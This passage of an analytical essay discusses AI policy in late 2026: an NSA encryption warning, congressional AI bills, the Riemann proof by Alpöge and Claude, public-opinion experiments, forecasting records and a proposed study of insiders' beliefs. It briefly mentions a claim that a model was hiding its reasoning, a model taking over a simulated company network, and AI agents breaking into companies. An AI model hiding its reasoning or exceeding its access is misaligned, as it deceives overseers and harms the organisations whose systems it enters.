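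Officials did not name the companies, and nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries came from released or unreleased models. The government could begin reacting when the companies made their private disclosures, on dates that remain secret, so the two days between Anthropic's publication and the NSA's warning do not show how fast it reacted.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, confirmed he was among those with early knowledge. "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote, as quoted in La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that backed the NSA's advice. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the agency had misunderstood a research paper, though some of them also sell services that customers would need to upgrade. Sabin adds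 that earlier viral rumours about AI breaking encryption had proved overblown.

The government had a much better reason for secrecy here than for hiding its framework for testing models, since publishing an attack would help people use it. The companies could still make their claims checkable later by publishing a hash of each finding, as Anthropic did in April with unfixed software flaws. The recommended action doesn't depend much on the secret, because organisations already had to replace these codes due to quantum computers. The warning mainly changed how soon they should do it. But the NSA noted that some equipment has its codes built in for life, and replacing that early is expensive. Sabin describes the usual answer, "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that their owners can swap one code for another. If Anthropic's doubts about lattices grow, organisations will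 need that ability for the new codes as well.

### The reaction in Congress

Members of Congress responded to the Axios report on the day it appeared. Representative Greg Casar, Democrat of Texas, said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees who had raised the alarm. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Senator Brian Schatz, Democrat of Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Direct testimony from the employees would improve the evidence, because a committee could ask each witness which tests they had run themselves and hear the sensitive details in private. The Democrats controlled no committee that could call such a hearing before January.

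The main bills predated the disclosures, so the legislators' urgency did not come from the proof, the anonymous staff or the NSA. *Congress moves at tech pace* records that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) appeared on 19 November, one day before the Riemann announcement and five days before the Axios report. One Republican and two Democrats back that outline, known as SAFE AI.

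| Proposal | First public | What it would do before a model's release | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Independent audits; the commerce secretary could suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee |
| Trahan's revision of it | November | Adds disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models | A draft without Obernolte's agreement |
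| Sanders and Casar's ban | 3 September | Permanently forbids developing "superintelligence" | Proposed |
| Amodei's outline | 30 November | Risk assessment before training or internal use; possible 60- to 90-day wait before a model helps build its successor | A company's proposal, not a bill |

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Independent organisations licensed by a new office in the Commerce Department would assess them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The power to suspend development goes further than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, whose ban would not have covered purely internal models. Its value would depend on how quickly officials learned of a danger from the audits and incident reports.

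Trahan's revision targets internal use more directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would have lost the ability to act first, as California did with internal-use reports, though supporters could argue that one set of rules is easier to follow.

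Sanders and Casar's ban covers systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans. The first criterion would be hard to apply because a model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis is better at mathematics than almost everyone, but may be worse than an ordinary office worker at many other tasks. A court would have to decide how many abilities a system must match or exceed to be covered, and a company would have to stop development before it could test whether its system met that standard.

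The waiting period in Amodei's outline would differ from the 30-day review in Trump's June order. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the waiting period as a delay before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Customers could get the model during the delay, so the wait would narrow insiders' lead over the public, whereas delaying a release widens it. However, inspectors would have to distinguish research on the next model from ordinary programming, and engineers use the same tools for both.

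Critics of a draft bill that Anthropic was reportedly circulating in Congress said the company was less ambitious in private. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that the bill combined stronger limits on state laws with weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, thought it was better on auditors' access to information. Bullock also saw a legitimate reason to limit emergency shutdown powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had already experienced something like this when it lost Fable 5 for eighteen days in June.

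None of these proposals had an expected compliance date. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found on 4 December that legislators still had no clear consensus on the core ideas. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. New York's RAISE Act gave companies about a year from its signing before it takes effect. A federal law passed in mid-2027 with the same notice would first apply in mid-2028.

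### The midterm elections and Nvidia

The politics of AI had already changed by the time Alpöge posted his note. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, it may have counted voters who were angry about electricity bills near a data centre but had no opinion about unreleased models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the result.

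The new majority will still need Republican votes. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes broad limits on AI, would take eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Wiblin thinks measures such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting might attract that many, but a strong general law probably would not.

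The Nvidia scandal also competed for attention. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of working for China. Huang resigned on 12 November and got his job back on 23 November after Trump lobbied the board. When Casar responded to the Axios report the next day, he called it "just as important as the news from Nvidia yesterday". AP attributed the greater sense of urgency in early December to Huang's appearances before Congress, not to the Riemann proof or the encryption warning.

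The scandal concerned sales of advanced chips to China, not the behaviour of an unreleased model, but it coincided with faster official action than the warnings from AI staff did. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put a major Nvidia customer and six other companies on its export blacklist. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Officials had worked on chip controls since 2022 and had drafts, licensing records and an enforcement office ready when the news broke. They had nothing similar in place for handling a claim that a model inside a company was hiding its reasoning.

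## What surveys, forecasts and experiments show about seeing AI and changing one's mind

GPT-4 stunned Bill Gates in September 2022, but nobody can know what he would have written about AI if he had not watched it take a biology exam. To measure how much seeing a model changes people's minds, researchers have to choose at random who sees it. The two groups will then differ only by chance in age, politics and earlier opinions, so a large difference in their later answers probably comes from seeing the model. Several teams have run experiments of roughly this kind with members of the public. They used AI that was already on sale, or only descriptions of it, and asked mostly about jobs.

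### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the experiment closest to hands-on access. In July 2023, the researchers encouraged 504 working-age adults in the UK to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and told another 537 to work without it. All 1,041 already had ChatGPT accounts. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. Half of the participants finished within about 28 minutes.

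Contrary to the researchers' predictions, using ChatGPT did not make people more worried about losing their jobs or more hostile to AI. Users were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. But they also favoured more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who would lose. They did not register this explanation before the experiment, so it needs a new test. With groups of this size, a difference on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a small increase in fear could have gone unnoticed.

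The result counts against a simple version of the argument that people want rules once they have used AI. But these participants had chosen to open accounts months earlier, and the tasks were harmless. People who improve an email with ChatGPT learn that it is handy, but they don't learn what they would from watching a model take over a simulated company network.

Surveys without random assignment can give the opposite impression. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 42% of American workers who used AI at work expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't use it. Using AI may have made them worried, but people whose work AI can do are also more likely to use it, and they would have reason to worry anyway. Months of daily use may also teach people something that half an hour does not, so the British experiment doesn't settle whether using AI makes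 people more worried.

### Watching and reading

*What If You See It?* (Anelli and colleagues, 2025), an unpublished manuscript, describes an experiment that was closer to a demonstration. Workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports in one sentence that the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. It doesn't give the direction or size of the effect. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 American and British managers also watched videos, but these summarised research on AI's effects.

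Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in October and early November 2024. They assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced statement combined the two.

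| Statement | Wants politicians to act | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to act. The pessimistic statement changed the answer of about one reader in fifteen. It had the largest effect in Italy, at 10.8 points, and no statistically clear effect in Germany. The effects were roughly twice as large among people who had understood the statements well, but these readers may also be easier to persuade for other reasons.

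These modest effects did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no difference between the groups in whether they wanted politicians to act. The three-paragraph statement was competing for participants' attention with Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. People's stated intentions were also a poor guide to their actions. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did, although the link did not appear until the end of the survey.

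For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. According to the abstract, nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

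ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the researchers ran this survey in March 2024, and that the 2060 forecast produced more worry about the next ten years than the 2026 forecast did. Menon and Zhang suspect that readers found the nearer date hard to believe. If they are right, an AI company employee who publicly predicts upheaval within two years may persuade fewer people than one who gives a later date, even if the nearer date is correct.

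Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophes raised concern, but participants still worried more about job losses, bias and disinformation. The study found no support for the common complaint that talk of future catastrophes distracts people from present harms.

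All of these participants formed their opinions before the events of 2026. In late 2024 Battiston and colleagues were trying to explain why AI was not a major political issue, but it had become one by the American elections of November 2026. People who have already read about AI agents breaking into companies may react more strongly to a warning, or less strongly because they have already made up their minds.

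### What the experiments can say about legislators

The accounts of Sam Altman's dinner with members of Congress, the Bletchley demonstrations and the Strawberry meetings record what some people said afterwards. They don't show what everyone in the room thought beforehand, or what similar officials who did not attend thought later. Mike Johnson's remark about the dinner shows that the demonstration unsettled him, but not that it changed what law he wanted.

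The experiments with the public can only partly fill this gap. An official who attends a private briefing can question the presenter, ask staff to investigate, and draft a bill the next morning. One committee chair who changes her mind can matter more than a hundred thousand voters who become slightly more worried. But she also hears urgent warnings about many other subjects, some of them from donors or voters in her district.

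An average could also hide opposite reactions, such as Johnson's unease at the dinner and Ro Khanna's reassurance. If a demonstration makes half the audience want stricter rules and half want weaker ones, the average will show no effect. Battiston and colleagues found a milder version of this. The optimistic statement reduced demand for political action among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic one made optimists more likely to mention job losses.

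### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI researchers know much more than the public about what released models can do, and their forecasts changed after ChatGPT came out. The research project AI Impacts asks them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* polled researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance of such AI by 2060. In the 2023 edition, the date was 2047.

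The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is a plausible explanation for the large shift of thirteen years between the two surveys. Most of the respondents could try these systems themselves, so the shift is evidence that public releases change expert opinion. It's weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because researchers also had a year of new papers and arguments to consider, and the two surveys didn't question exactly the same people.

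The wording of the question had a much bigger effect than that year of progress. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answers should be about the same, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. But researchers in the 2023 edition gave 2116 as the date for a 50% chance, 69 years later than their date for tasks. The date for occupations had also moved earlier, from 2164, so the direction of change is more reliable than any particular year.

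For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a panel in April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 2047. The definition of AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

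In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, showed much earlier dates: August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Its users may have been more impressed by recent models than the institute's panel was, but they were also answering questions with different definitions. Comparing 2028 directly with 2050 therefore exaggerates how much the two groups disagree.

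### Forecasting the Riemann proof

Disputes over definitions are less likely when a forecast concerns a particular theorem. After Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that just one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Mowshowitz reproduces a Metaculus chart from just before the announcement. The chart supports Yudkowsky's claim and shows that as recently as July, forecasters had expected a proof in the 2040s.

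An older forecast, from November 2025, put the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even further off, in December 2059. That forecast question was listed on Metaculus beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The Riemann hypothesis is one of several problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers these prizes. Metaculus users also predicted when an AI working alone would solve any of them and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal.

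| Date of the forecast | Riemann hypothesis proved | AI alone settles a prize problem |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | — | December 2033 |
| July 2025 | — | July 2036 |
| August 2025 | — | August 2035 |
| November 2025 | December 2059 | June 2035 |
| June 2026 | — | December 2035 |
| July 2026 | 2040s | — |
| Just before 20 November 2026 | 2035 | — |

The Riemann dates may come from two different questions, so the apparent jump from 2059 to the 2040s may partly reflect different groups of forecasters. Yudkowsky is right about the number on the site, but it probably made forecasters look slower than they were. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update continuously, so some of the predictions in the median were old. He thinks their true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

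Forecasters had some warning. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions that in September OpenAI had released a solution to another of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This may help explain why the forecast date became at least five years earlier between July and November, though it was still off by about nine years.

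The forecast for an AI working alone moved in the other direction. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the date in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved two years later, although an OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad during that period. The event was about 8.9 years away by the first forecast and about 9.5 years away by the second. Forecasters who always expect something in nine years will move their date a year later every year, however much progress they see.

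Only 14 to 20 people forecast this question, so two or three of them could move the median by years. Alpöge's proof doesn't settle the question either, because he guided the work and no journal had published it. In January 2025, a larger group of 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* gave a 58% chance, which implies a median date before 2028. Yet in November of that year, 61 forecasters on a similar question gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution, so anyone quoting "the forecast" could choose between quite different ones on the same website.

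#### A failure that was out of date in three months

Anthropic gave outsiders an honest report of its model's limits. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, explains that an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

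That was a sensible reading of the evidence in August. By 16 November, according to Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude had a proof. For the next four days, at least one Anthropic employee knew that a forecast of 2035 was wrong, while outsiders could not know it. In this case, private knowledge explains the difference between an insider's view and the public forecast.

#### Overreacting after the announcement

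Some bettors on a prediction market quickly changed their minds about how soon someone would settle P versus NP, the prize problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Before the Riemann proof, the market price implied about a 5% chance that someone would settle it before 2028. Within a week of the proof, the price implied a chance above 50%.

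A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 50% means even odds. To justify a move from 5% to 50% by the proof alone, a bettor would have to think the proof was at least 19 times as likely in a world where someone was about to settle P versus NP as in one where nobody was. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of the year, 37 days away, which he thought was too high.

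These bettors resemble spectators at a good demonstration more than the participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment do. The bettors follow AI closely and had just watched it do something they thought was years away, while the participants had only read a sentence about what experts expected. But the bettors were also volunteers with a strong interest in the subject, so the comparison can't show how much of their reaction came from the proof itself rather than from the kind of people they were.

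### Insiders, outside experts and the public

Leaders of AI companies have usually predicted advanced AI sooner than outside experts have. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, who predicted at the World Economic Forum that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected a roughly similar achievement more than twenty years later. Amodei's date had not yet passed by the end of 2026.

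*When Will AI Transform Society?*, a 2025 survey of 1,026 Swedes, found that people generally considered the most transformative developments unlikely. Their expectations matched neither predictions of catastrophe nor predictions of a technological golden age. The paper raises the concern that such doubts could lead governments to spend too little on safety, but it also says it's unclear how well informed these guesses are.

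*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a repeated survey in which American adults felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Support for slowing down advanced AI was widespread, and support for banning technologies related to AI sentience increased. ChatGPT and a great deal of news coverage both appeared during this period, and the survey can't separate their effects.

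People closer to the technology aren't always more alarmed by it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 members of the American public, and found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. About three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally. Pew asked whether AI would do good, while most of the forecasts above are about how soon it will arrive.

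These comparisons also group people differently. Pew's experts worked across the field, so most were not testing unreleased models at Anthropic or OpenAI. People inside the companies signed the July 2026 staff statement, but they had not given dates or probabilities to compare with outsiders'. A fair comparison would require asking insiders and outsiders the same questions in the same week.

### Why insiders may differ without knowing more

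If such a comparison found that company staff expected human-level AI much sooner than other researchers did, the difference might come from views the staff held before they joined rather than from anything they saw in unreleased models.

Someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world has a strong reason to work where people are building it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect human-level AI within five years. If half of those 200 join a leading AI company and only a tenth of the other 800 do, the companies will employ 100 people who expect human-level AI that soon and 80 who don't. About 56% of their staff will then hold a view that only 20% of the full group holds, even if nobody has seen an unreleased model.

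People also adopt the views of their colleagues. A new employee who hears every day that AI research will soon be automated may come to believe it without looking at any test results. If most of those colleagues joined because they already believed it, she may mistake their agreement for independent evidence. Staff who stop believing in rapid progress are also more likely to leave, so those who remain look more united.

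Employees with shares also have a financial reason to believe in rapid progress, because they become richer if investors expect their company's models to be powerful. They have a reason to play down dangers that might lead to a pause, too. A university researcher may have the opposite interest if her grants depend on the idea that current methods will fail. Most of these people are probably sincere, because a financial interest can influence which arguments people find convincing without their noticing.

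The insiders may still be right. Those who chose to join may have been better judges of AI from the start, and cautious forecasters were further off about the Riemann proof than bold ones. But outsiders need to know how alarmed staff would have been without access before treating their alarm as evidence about an unreleased model.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could survey people who have a job offer from an AI company but have not yet started work. They would ask how soon various capabilities will appear and how soon governments should regulate them, then repeat the questions after three, six and twelve months. If people who accept the offer already expect faster progress than those who decline, that initial gap cannot come from access to the company's models. If the gap grows after the first group starts work, working at the company is probably changing their minds.

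That growth could still come from access, colleagues or shares. Companies could isolate the effect of access by choosing at random which teams get a new model two weeks early, with teams that need it for safety work left out of the lottery. Many companies already introduce new models to a few teams first. Every team would have the same employer and much the same financial interest, but only some would have used the model. Early teams would tell other staff some of what they learned, which would make the measured effect too small. Choosing whole offices instead of small teams would reduce this problem.

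The study should also check whether access makes people more accurate, because a vivid demonstration can move someone's forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose that before a test by an outside evaluator, each participant gives a probability p that a model will pass. Researchers can score the forecast as

(p − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the model passes and 0.81 if it fails, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. If access gives people real knowledge, the early teams should have lower average scores than the others. If it only excites them, they will give higher probabilities without getting better scores.

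Researchers should also compare company staff with outsiders who were just as confident about rapid progress before the study began. In a year of fast progress, everyone who expected it will look well informed, including people who were only lucky. An insider with useful private knowledge should do better than an equally confident outsider on questions about her own company's next model, but one who merely joined because of her beliefs should not. Researchers would have to exclude questions about release dates and other things that staff can influence, and keep the answers sealed until the results were public.

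Money is the hardest influence to isolate because a company is unlikely to assign shares at random. Researchers could compare employees with contractors and embedded evaluators who see the same models but own no shares. This comparison would be suggestive at best, since METR's six evaluators at Anthropic are too few and differ from employees in training and purpose.

In a separate experiment, researchers could randomly assign officials to watch a demonstration of the presenter's best results, read a full count of successes and failures on the same tasks, use the model themselves for a day, or see nothing until later. Another group would watch an equally polished demonstration of a model already on sale. If that demonstration changed minds as much as the one of the new model, the effect would come from the occasion rather than the unreleased technology. Everyone would answer the same questions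 before the session, the next day and three months later, because an effect that fades after the next news story is of little use to policymakers.

Such an experiment would need about 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 6.7 points that Battiston and colleagues measured. Even if all 535 voting members of the US Congress took part and were split into just two groups, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect would be about 12 points. Asking members the same questions beforehand would make smaller effects detectable, but congressional staff and the more than 7,000 state legislators would be a more realistic sample.
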